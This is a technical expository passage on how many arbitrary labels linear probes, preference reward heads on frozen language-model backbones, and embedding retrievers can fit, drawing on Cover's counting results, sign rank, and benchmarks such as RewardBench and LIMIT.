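$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\sigma(\gamma Z)\,\Phi(mZ)+\sigma(-\gamma Z)\,\Phi(-mZ)\big],$$

where Z is standard normal. At m = 0 this is 50%, and as m grows it approaches the best possible accuracy in the table of thresholds, such as 78% for γ = 2. In the limit of large N and d, the lengths a and b depend only on the signal γ, the penalty and the ratio N/d. The penalty does not simply trade accuracy for caution. Accuracy can rise and then fall as the penalty increases.

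The theory also predicts how much the direction varies from one training set to another. If two probes are trained on independent samples, their off-target parts are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the probes is about a²/(a² + b²).

To test the first prediction, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data for each of 12 combinations of model, data set and layer. They put summary statistics of the probe's scores into the accuracy formula and compared the result with the measured accuracy. The median rank correlation was 0.86 and the median linear correlation was 0.90. These figures overstate the agreement, because for each combination they come from the penalty that gave the best rank correlation. Since d was fixed within each combination, the test also can't distinguish an effect of N/d from an effect of N.

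The benchmark covers six models, from 3 to 70 billion weights, and six data sets. The accuracies below are averages over all 36 combinations of model and data set, each at the layer that did best in validation. Stability is the average absolute cosine between directions that were each trained after dropping a random 20% of the data. The table gives its median over 18 combinations.

| Method | Accuracy | Stability |
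|---|---|---|
| Ridge with tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Ridge with fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace, which models a distribution of directions | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| xRFM, a non-linear method | 86.4% | 0.70 |

Tuning one number therefore gains three percentage points, about as much as any change of method in the table. The stability figures are higher than they would be for independent samples, because any two of the reduced training sets share most of their examples. High stability also does not make a direction correct. The difference between class averages barely changes when examples are dropped, but it is the least accurate method.

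How the data is split also matters. In the main benchmark, statements about the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets. With that split, RAPTOR led xRFM by 1.94 points on CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject in the same set, the lead shrank to 0.01 points. Both methods became more accurate, which suggests that memorising subjects had been hurting the probes, as it would if the same subject appeared in both true and false statements.

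### Untrained networks as a baseline

Good held-out accuracy does not show that the frozen model learned anything about the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough activations, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from a network with random weights.

Their argument starts from a huge family of random features ψ, each a fixed function of the input x with randomly drawn parameters ω. Suppose that the property z can be written as a weighted average over the whole family:

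$$z(x)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big].$$

A network with d random features has a sample of d members of the family. A probe can give each of them its weight β(ω) divided by d, which turns the average over the family into an average over the sample. The expected squared error is then at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R² bounds the average of β². For k properties, a total error of at most ε, and a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to have

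$$d\ \ge\ \frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\varepsilon\,\delta}.$$

None of this requires training the network. In practice, the required d depends on R, which is small for simple, smooth properties and may be enormous for complicated ones. The result also shows only that suitable weights exist, not how many labelled examples are needed to find them.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two hidden numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed random map turned the two numbers into 256 cosines, and a two-layer network received only the cosines. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe on a network with random weights recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, as well as a probe on a trained network did.

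What separated the networks was prediction in the opposite direction. *Reverse R²* is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the hidden numbers can explain. If the activations are f = Az + ε, with ε uncorrelated with z, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=\frac{\text{variance of }Az}{\text{variance of }Az+\text{variance of }\varepsilon},$$

where each variance is summed over all activations. Suppose that one of 4,096 equally strong, independent activations carries truth and the rest carry other things. A probe reads truth perfectly, but reverse R² is only 1/4,096.

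At a width of 1,024, probes recovered the hidden numbers perfectly from all three kinds of network. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a network trained to output the two numbers, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights throughout the network. Reading a number from a low-variance direction takes a large readout weight, so Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty leads the network to encode the numbers it must output in its highest-variance directions. The top two directions held 99.6% of the variance in the network with weight decay, compared with about 25% in the untrained network.

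They then turned to six vision transformers, which are networks trained on large collections of images. The test images were computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, 10,000 in each of two visual styles, and the probes had to read 12 position coordinates. Twelve factors can explain at most as much variance as the 12 strongest directions hold, so the table also gives reverse R² as a share of that ceiling. Each cell shows the trained network first and an untrained copy second:

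| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
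| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The untrained copies account for at least half of the probe's R² in every row. Training raises probe R² and multiplies reverse R² by about seven to eleven, but the positions still account for only about a third of the variance they could. The last column shows results on the style the probes were not trained on, where training the model made almost no difference for CLIP. ResNet-50, an older type of network, had a slightly higher probe R² untrained (0.95) than trained (0.93).

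The penalty also affects this comparison, because the untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the trained networks, so the same penalty restricted their probes far more. The probe on the untrained base version of DINOv3 had an R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a tuned one. Using the same penalty for both networks can therefore greatly overstate what training contributed.

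A high reverse R² does not prove that a network has learned anything either. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of a single object in a plain setting, probes on trained and untrained DINOv3 both had an R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. Simple factors such as colour and size account for most of the differences between these pictures, so they also account for most of the differences between the representations of an untrained network that stay close to its input. The comparison can also depend on how the factors are coded, since recoding them reversed which network scored higher in two of six combinations of network and picture set.

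Kutluozen and colleagues therefore take a low score to rule out that the chosen factors dominate the activations linearly, but they do not take a high score to establish that the network has learned such a representation. A factor can also be present despite a low score if it lies along a weak direction or a curved surface.

They tested only vision networks. Earlier experiments on language models found that probes on random or scrambled weights could still detect the sentiment of film reviews and the presence of "not", both of which depend largely on the words used. Truth is harder to detect in an untrained network. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance in most data sets, and random weights add no facts to the wording. A probe trained on such a network with labels for other cities therefore has no way to work out which country Calgary is in.

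For factual statements, accuracy on unseen subjects is therefore much better evidence of learning than accuracy on object positions. When Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR on statements about cities that were absent from the training and validation data, its accuracy at the best layers averaged 99.4% across six models. Those facts must have come from the language models, although a probe that detects matching names would do equally well on any set of statements without negation.

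## A reward head trained on preferences

A reward head trained on an annotator's choices between two responses has the same capacity as a probe, 2d coin-flip choices, if no response appears in more than one comparison. Rankings, repeated responses and real agreement among annotators all change that number.

### One comparison, one point

The standard preference model for such choices is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. If response a beats response b, its loss is

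$$-\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\log\!\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(h_a-h_b)}\right).$$

This is exactly the loss of a logistic probe on the single point h_a − h_b with the label plus.

Adding the same amount to both scores, as a bias does, leaves their difference unchanged, so the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The added amount can differ between prompts, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, as Li and colleagues point out. Directions that carry only information about the prompt also cancel. If 1,000 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions depended on the prompt alone, the difference vectors would span only 3,096 dimensions, and the capacity would be 6,192 comparisons.

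Suppose a coin flip decides each of N comparisons between 2N different responses. If the N difference vectors are in general position, Cover's 1965 theorem applies to them, so the chance of a perfect fit is one half at N = 2d.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that *reward-lens* (2026) analyses, has a single head and an activation width d of 4,096. A head on frozen activations of that width could fit almost any set of choices for 5,000 independent coin-flip comparisons, failing on fewer than one set in 10^470. With 10,000 comparisons, it could perfectly fit fewer than one set in 10^70, though a least-squares head would still get about 80% of the choices right on the training data.

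### Comparisons that share responses

Suppose that annotators compare three responses and prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The three difference vectors add up to zero:

$$(h_a-h_b)+(h_b-h_c)+(h_c-h_a)=0.$$

A reward head cannot fit three labels that prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The three reward differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The same holds for any scalar reward, however large the network that computes it, because fitting the labels would require r_a > r_b > r_c > r_a.

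If coin flips decide the three comparisons among three responses, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The head therefore cannot fit the labels a quarter of the time, even though three comparisons are far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. For four responses and six comparisons, only 24 of the 64 outcomes are consistent with a ranking. For ten responses and 45 comparisons, the share is about one in ten million.

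Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If three people rank the responses abc, bca and cab, a majority of two to one prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. No scalar reward can fit all three majority preferences, although one can fit each person's choices. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) cites this limitation of the Bradley–Terry model and mentions an alternative, a model that reads both responses together and outputs a preference without first scoring each one.

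Some training methods deliberately reuse responses. Li and colleagues use a loss that takes eight pairs at a time and compares every chosen response with every rejected one. This makes 64 comparisons, but the difference vectors between the 16 responses span at most 15 dimensions. The comparisons within a batch can't form a cycle, because each one ranks a chosen response above a rejected one.

This loss is harder to satisfy than the original choices because a chosen response must also score higher than rejected responses to other prompts. If training eventually compared every chosen response with every rejected one, a perfect fit would require a single threshold separating all 2N responses. For unrelated responses and random choices, such a threshold exists only up to about d pairs, half the usual capacity.

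### How many rankings a linear score can produce

When one person ranks a list of responses, the choices cannot form a cycle, so we need to count the possible rankings. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the rankings an art judge can produce by scoring n paintings with a weighted average of d numerical attributes. A reward head does the same with responses in place of paintings and activations in place of attributes.

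Let Q(n,d) be the number of rankings that some weight vector produces. General position here means that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. The count satisfies

$$Q(n+1,d)=Q(n,d)+n\,Q(n,d-1),$$

with Q(2,d) = 2 in any number of dimensions and Q(n,1) = 2 for any list of two or more.

The proof works in the space of weight vectors. For each pair of responses, the weight vectors that score the two equally form a plane through the origin. These planes divide the space into regions, each with its own ranking. A new response adds n planes, one for its tie with each old response. By the same kind of projection as in the 1965 proof, the old planes cut each new plane into Q(n,d−1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two.

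Two new planes cross only at weight vectors where the new response ties with two old ones. Those two old responses then tie with each other, so the crossing lies on an old boundary and not inside an old region. The n new planes therefore add n·Q(n,d−1) regions in total.

| Responses n | All rankings | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
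| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |

For four responses in two dimensions, the recurrence gives Q(3,2) + 3·Q(3,1) = 6 + 6 = 12 of the 24 rankings. Counting directly also gives 12. Four responses make six pairs, and each pair swaps places twice as the weight vector turns through a full circle. The 12 swaps divide the circle into 12 arcs, each with its own ranking.

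The positions of the points determine which 12 rankings are available. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, any response can come first. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, its score is a weighted average of theirs, so no reward head can rank that response first or last.

Repeating the recurrence gives a closed form,

$$Q(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}S_k,$$

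where S_k is the sum of all products of k different numbers from the list 2, 3, …, n−1, and S_0 is 1. For n = 4 and d = 2, this is 2(1 + 2 + 3) = 12. The terms run up to k = n−2, and all of them together give 2·3·4·…·n = n!. Every term is positive, so leaving any out makes the count smaller than n!. A head can therefore produce every ranking only if d is at least n−1. With 4,096 weights, that means any ranking of 4,097 responses.

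Cover also restated the count in terms of coin flips. The probability that a linear head can produce a random ranking of n responses equals the probability of getting at most d−1 tails in n−2 flips, where the coins come up heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/n. The later coins nearly always land tails, so each further response uses up almost a whole dimension. A head with 4,096 weights has an even chance of fitting a random ranking of about 4,105 responses.

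Preference data more often consists of short lists, one for each prompt. Adding a response to a list of j responses uses up a dimension with probability j/(j+1), so a random ranking of k responses uses up an average of

$$\frac12+\frac23+\dots+\frac{k-1}{k}$$

dimensions. If the lists share no responses, these costs add up:

| Responses per prompt | Dimensions used per prompt | Prompts for 4,096 weights | Comparisons these contain |
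|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 1.17 | about 3,510 | about 10,500 |
| 4 | 1.92 | about 2,140 | about 12,800 |
| 10 | 7.07 | about 580 | about 26,100 |

Comparisons taken from rankings can thus exceed 2d, because many of them follow from the others.

A linear score has trouble representing a preference for intermediate values. If reply length were the only activation, a head could rank the longest or the shortest reply first, but never one in between. A reward based on closeness to an ideal point could rank a middle reply first. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) describes voters who rank candidates by their distance from the voter's own position on each issue. With four candidates and two issues, up to 18 of the 24 rankings are possible, by a 1977 theorem of Good and Tideman. Cover showed that ranking by distance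 is equivalent to ranking by a linear score with each vector's squared length as an extra feature.

### Heads on frozen backbones

In reward modelling, the network beneath the head is called the *backbone*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives two reasons for freezing it: retraining a full reward model during reinforcement learning takes too much compute, and earlier work found that retraining only the last layer on a smaller data set can make a network more robust.

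Wang and colleagues built an early example, ArmoRM, on the language model Llama-3 8B. They fitted 19 linear heads, each to a different rating, such as helpfulness, honesty or code readability. They kept the language model frozen, so they could save its activations and fit the heads on a CPU. The ratings came from eight data sets with about 585,000 examples. Most examples had only a few of the 19 ratings, and they fitted each head only on the examples that had its rating.

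Heads therefore differ greatly in how much of their training data they can memorise. One had about 13,000 examples for 4,096 weights. Least squares would have explained about 32% of the variance in its training ratings even if they had been pure noise. For a head trained on the largest data set, with 240,000 examples, the figure is under 2%.

A small non-linear network combines the 19 ratings into one reward, weighting each rating according to the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained this network on roughly a million preference pairs, again with the backbone frozen. The full model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test set of response pairs, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied the backbone. The gain reflects the new heads, the extra network and its training data together, so it doesn't show how much the linear heads contribute on their own.

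Li and colleagues train a single linear head without human preferences. They change one detail in each web caption, such as the colour of a fence, and train the head to score the original higher. With the largest backbone, which has 32 billion parameters, the head got 72.4% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench right, against a published 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On another benchmark, the head scored 59.9%, while the same backbone scored 64.6% when prompted to judge the pairs itself, so the head did not extract everything the frozen model contained.

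Whether freezing the model lowered accuracy depended on the training pairs. With edited captions, the frozen head matched full fine-tuning using about a thousandth of the compute. With 15,000 pairs from a curated preference collection, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, 11 points above the frozen head. An edited caption differs from the original in one fact, whereas two independently written responses differ in many ways. That may be why a single fixed direction was enough only for the edited captions.

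In a later experiment, the same team trained a head on 3,462 pairs of a model's own outputs, which an automatic checker had sorted into right and wrong. Even their smallest head, with 2,048 weights, could almost certainly fit coin-flip labels on that many independent pairs, so a perfect training score would have been weak evidence that the head had learned to tell right from wrong. Its usefulness in picking the best of 16 captions is better evidence. Selecting captions this way lowered the share that mention an object absent from the picture by 5.1 percentage points, and by 4.1 points on a captioning task the head had not trained on. The checker and the evaluation use the same measure, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

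Training can also stop long before a head has fit as many labels as it could. *OR Else* puts a small non-linear head with about a million weights on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trains it for three passes over 8,000 preference pairs. It reports 60–61% accuracy on the training pairs. A least-squares linear head on the same 2,048 activations would reach about 72% on 8,000 labels set by independent coin flips. It is therefore hard to tell from the training accuracy whether the head learned real preferences, or from its number of weights how much it memorised.

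### Disagreement and noise

If two annotators often disagree about the same pair, some of the labels in a preference set must be noise for any single head. Li and colleagues give disagreement as one of their reasons for avoiding human labels. A simple model shows how much of it a head could memorise. Suppose every pair has a usual answer, and each annotator independently departs from it with probability ε. Two annotators then agree with probability

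$$(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2,$$

so an agreement rate of 75% would mean that about 15% of the labels are wrong.

Suppose also that the usual answers follow one direction in the activations exactly, and that the difference vectors are Gaussian. The threshold formula of Candès and Sur, with this error rate in place of logistic noise, gives the largest set that a head can fit perfectly, errors included:

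| Agreement between two annotators | Wrong labels | Comparisons per dimension | Comparisons for 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 8,192 |
| 65% | 23% | 2.3 | about 9,500 |
| 75% | 15% | 2.6 | about 10,800 |
| 85% | 8% | 3.2 | about 13,100 |
| 95% | 3% | 4.8 | about 19,800 |

At 75% agreement, about 1,460 of 10,000 comparisons have wrong labels. A head with 4,096 weights can fit every one of them, although it could not fit 10,000 labels chosen by coin flip. In practice, annotators probably disagree most about close pairs, where wrong labels are easier to fit than on clear pairs, so the true thresholds would be higher.

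A penalty on large weights limits this memorisation. Li and colleagues derive the weight vector that a penalised Bradley–Terry head settles on. For an ordinary penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and without their extra scaling factor, it is

$$w=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-w\cdot x)\,x\big],$$

where x is the chosen vector minus the rejected one and the average runs over all training pairs. The factor σ(−w·x) is the probability that the head still gives to the wrong order. A pair that the head ranks correctly by 4 points gets a factor of 0.018, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 4 points gets 0.982. A mislabelled pair therefore pulls on the weights about 55 times as hard as a clear, correctly labelled one.

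The penalty limits how much one pair can change its own score. A pair with a score of zero, the point at which it switches, has a factor of one half, so it adds ‖x‖²/(2λN) to its own score. If each activation has a variance of 1, then ‖x‖² is about 8,192 for two unrelated responses in 4,096 dimensions, and with 10,000 pairs the contribution is about 0.41/λ. If the other pairs together give a mislabelled pair a score of −2, the head can memorise the wrong label only when λ is below about 0.2.

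Tuning matters less when the labels contain little noise. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and score scaling on their edited captions. All 540 ranked at least 99.5% of pairs of the same kind correctly, and choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 percentage points.

Held-out comparisons reveal memorisation, but they contain wrong labels too. If 15% of labels are wrong, a head that always picks the response most annotators prefer scores about 85% on both the training set and new pairs. A head with training accuracy well above 85% has therefore fitted noise, and held-out accuracy of 80% is only about five points below the ceiling. Taking the majority vote of three independent annotators for each test pair would cut the wrong labels from 15% to about 6%. Comparisons that share responses should also stay on the same side of the split.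 Otherwise, a head that has memorised that a beats b and b beats c will also rank a above c when tested on that pair.

Some disagreement reflects differences in what people want rather than noise. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, gave each user a separate head on shared features. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as length or share of adverbs. They trained Google's Gemma 2B on choices by 60 such users to produce 32 features, froze it, and then fitted a 32-weight head for each of 500 new users.

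| Comparisons per new user | Chance that 32 weights fit coin-flip choices | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 58.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 70.5% |
| 30 | 100% | 76.6% |
| 50 | about 98% | 77.7% |
| 70 | about 24% | 78.4% |
| 90 | about 0.3% | 79.0% |

A head with 32 weights can fit any choices on 30 comparisons in general position, yet after training on 30 comparisons it predicted new choices with 77% accuracy. The accuracy came from the features, which training had shaped to fit how users differ. A single reward model for everyone reached about 63%. Separate heads with 1,024 weights each, 32 times the capacity, also reached only about 63% when trained on ten comparisons per user, using features from a model trained without telling users apart.

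The simulated users were perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models, trained on human preferences, as the users. Their method then matched or beat the single model in most cases.

Collecting more comparisons from the same few people does not remove this kind of disagreement. Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs, but another shrinks only with more annotators. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a new annotator.

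### When the features move too

In many reward models, including the two in *CRISP* (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), the backbone is trained along with the head. After training, the final activations are fixed, and the head can separate only C(N,d) of their 2^N labellings. But the coin-flip argument requires labels that are independent of the activations, and training the backbone makes the activations depend on the labels. Training can push the difference vectors of thousands of arbitrary choices towards the same side of a plane, so 2d is no longer a limit. Cyclic preferences remain impossible to fit because the output is still a single score.

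A frozen backbone may itself have been trained on preferences. ArmoRM's backbone came from a finished reward model, and Gemma learned its 32 features from the choices of 60 users. The number of arbitrary labels a head can fit refers to labels introduced after the backbone is frozen, not to those used to train it.

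## Many behaviours read from one representation at once

ArmoRM reads 19 ratings from one frozen representation, and a search engine can in effect use a new head for every query. If the representation is fixed, Cover's count applies to each head separately. If the representation can be chosen to suit all the behaviours together, the number of dimensions needed depends mainly on how many inputs each behaviour applies to. Arbitrary behaviours that apply to about half of the inputs need many dimensions even in the best representation, but if each behaviour applies to at most k inputs, 2k+1 dimensions are enough.

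### The sign rank of a table

The labels of K behaviours on N inputs form a table Y of plus and minus ones, with a row for each input and a column for each behaviour. Each row of a matrix H holds d numbers for one input, and each column of a matrix W holds the weight vector for one behaviour. The heads reproduce the table if every entry of HW has the same sign as the matching entry of Y. The *sign rank* of Y is the smallest d for which some H and W do this.

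The sign rank never exceeds N or K. With K dimensions, each behaviour can have its own direction, so 19 dimensions are enough for any 19 yes/no ratings of any number of responses. The sign rank can also be far smaller than either N or K. For example, each of 1,000 behaviours might apply to just one of 1,000 inputs. If the inputs lie on a circle in a plane, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so two dimensions and a bias are enough and the sign rank is at most 3.

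Most tables are much harder. In 1985, Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl proved that almost all n × n tables have a sign rank of at least n/32, and that none needs more than about n/2. The lower limit comes from counting. Each entry of HW is a polynomial of degree 2 in the d(N+K) adjustable numbers in H and W, and a 1968 theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many patterns of signs such polynomials can produce. When NK is at least d(N+K), they produce at most

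$$\left(\frac{8e\,NK}{d\,(N+K)}\right)^{d(N+K)}$$

of the 2^(NK) possible tables. For square tables this gives a limit of about n/15, somewhat stronger than the published n/32.

With 4,096 dimensions, linear readouts can produce fewer than one in 2^4,000,000 of the possible label tables for 60,000 behaviours on 60,000 inputs, whatever the features. By Cover's count, linear readouts from random features in 4,096 dimensions have about a 96% chance of fitting all of 7,800 behaviours with coin-flip labels on 7,800 inputs. Tailoring the features to the behaviours can therefore raise both the number of behaviours and the number of inputs by a factor of less than eight.

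A table can need many dimensions even if it is far from arbitrary. A table's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its behaviours show every combination of labels, is at most its sign rank. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) shows that N × N tables with a VC dimension of 1 have a sign rank of at most 3, but that with a VC dimension of 2, the largest sign rank grows roughly as √N.

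The limit remains even when some mistakes are allowed. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) proves that for any fixed error rate below one half, the number of dimensions must still grow at least in proportion to the VC dimension. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows that some sets of comparisons among three items fit perfectly in D dimensions, but that below a constant fraction of D, no arrangement does much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

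### Behaviours that apply to few inputs

If each behaviour applies to at most k inputs, 2k+1 dimensions are enough for any number of inputs and behaviours. To prove this, place the inputs at different points t₁, …, t_N on a line and give input i the features

$$h_i=(1,\;t_i,\;t_i^2,\;\dots,\;t_i^{2k}).$$

A head on these features computes a polynomial of degree at most 2k in t, with its weights as the coefficients. For a behaviour that applies to the inputs in a set S, choose

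$$p(t)=\varepsilon-\prod_{j\in S}(t-t_j)^2 .$$

The product is zero at every input in S, so the score there is the positive number ε. At every other input the product is positive, and a small enough ε makes the score negative. Since S has at most k members, the degree is at most 2k.

For example, put five inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and suppose that a behaviour applies to the second and fourth. With ε = ½, the polynomial is

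$$p(t)=\tfrac12-(t-2)^2(t-4)^2=-63.5+96t-52t^2+12t^3-t^4 .$$

The five scores are −8.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −8.5, so the weight vector (−63.5, 96, −52, 12, −1) labels all five inputs correctly.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) trace this construction to the same 1985 work and note that it cannot be improved in general. If there are at least 3k+1 inputs and every set of k has its own behaviour, 2k+1 dimensions are necessary.

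### The LIMIT experiment

Search systems offer a practical test with very many heads. An *embedding model* converts each document into a vector in advance, then converts a query into a vector of the same length and returns the documents with the highest dot products. The documents are the inputs, and the query's vector is a head that should score the relevant documents above the rest. The model has to compute this head from the words of the query, whereas an ordinary head is fitted to labels.

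Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built a data set called LIMIT to make this hard while keeping the language simple. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of its 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?" and exactly two relevant documents. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version has only those 46 documents.

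The scores below are *recall*, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results, for each model at its largest size in the test:

| Model | Dimensions | 46 documents, top 2 | 46 documents, top 20 | 50,000 documents, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 97.7% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 90.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
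| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5% | 85.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 73.8% | 4.8% |
| Arctic Embed | 1,024 | 19.4% | 76.0% | 3.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | – | 83.5% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (word matching) | – | 97.8% | 100% | 93.6% |

Picking documents at random would score 4.3% in the first column and 43.5% in the second. BM25, a decades-old method, does best because the queries repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together.

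To find out what the dimension alone allows, Weller and colleagues removed the language model. They gave every document and every query a free vector of length 1 and adjusted the vectors directly to make every pair of documents retrievable. For each dimension, they added documents one at a time until the optimisation failed:

| Dimensions | Documents at which the optimisation failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
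| 8 | 28 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 16 | 79 |
| 24 | 170 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these sizes closely. Extended far beyond the data, it predicts a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings cannot represent every pair of documents on the web.

But their own results rule out dimension as the reason for the poor scores. Free vectors with 12 dimensions can put the relevant documents in the top two out of 46, while models with up to 4,096 dimensions put barely half of them there. Some models also stopped improving as dimensions were added. Qwen3 Embedding scored 19.5% with 2,048 dimensions and 19.0% with 4,096.

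### Margins, precision and training

In theory, four dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from any number of documents. (The fifth in the formula 2k+1 sets a threshold, which a ranking doesn't need.) Space the documents evenly around a circle, and give the one at angle t the vector

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t),$$

which has length 1. To retrieve the documents at angles a and b, use the score

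$$-\big(1-\cos(t-a)\big)\big(1-\cos(t-b)\big).$$

It is zero for those two documents and negative for all others. Expanding it gives a weighted sum of the four features plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The winning documents score only slightly higher than the others. The hardest pair to retrieve has one other document between its members. If the query vector has length 1, that document scores about 0.00003 lower than the pair when there are 46 documents, and about 10^−10 lower when there are 1,000. The scores are around 0.5, where 16-bit numbers are too coarse to represent the gap for 46 documents and 32-bit numbers are too coarse for 1,000. In the current version of their paper, Weller and colleagues likewise say that the sparse construction needs unlimited precision in general.

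With a required margin, the number of documents matters again. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that relevant documents must lead by at least 2κ. Weller and colleagues show that the query vectors for two different sets must then lie at least 2κ apart. Only so many vectors fit on a sphere at that spacing, so retrieving every set of k documents out of N requires

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{N}{k}}{\log(1+1/\kappa)} .$$

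For κ = 0.1, this is 9 dimensions for pairs from 50,000 documents, 425 for sets of 100 from a million, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000 from a million.

The bound gives a number of dimensions that is necessary but may not be sufficient. With no limit on dimension, the best margin for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(N/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of that margin.

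The proof that few dimensions suffice starts from vectors with the best margin and projects them onto random directions. Once the sign of every irrelevant document's vector is flipped, a query vector with margin κ exists exactly when every weighted average of the document vectors has length at least κ. Each weighted average is close to a plain average of on the order of 1/κ² vectors. The projection therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these plain averages, and the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of plain averages.

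A table with a small sign rank may not have a usable margin. Hatami, Hosseini and Lovett, in *Sign rank vs Discrepancy*, constructed tables with a sign rank of 3 whose discrepancy shrinks as a power of the table's size. Discrepancy matches the best margin up to a constant factor, so adding dimensions cannot give these tables a large margin.

The training objective explains much of the gap between the theory and the free-vector test. Weller and colleagues minimised the *InfoNCE loss*, which compares the relevant documents with all documents for each query. Their version adds the scores of the two relevant documents together, so a query can lower its loss by matching only one of them. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the test with a *sigmoid loss*, which treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes/no question. It succeeded with close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the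 number of documents. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) had shown that this loss approaches zero only when a threshold separates all the matches from all the non-matches, which is why it suits this task. The critical sizes in the table therefore measure one training method, and extrapolating them to the web does not give a geometric limit.

Another 2026 reply, *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, also proves that the required dimension depends only on k if no margin is needed. It reports that simple embedding methods can overfit LIMIT and beat the published scores of the large models.

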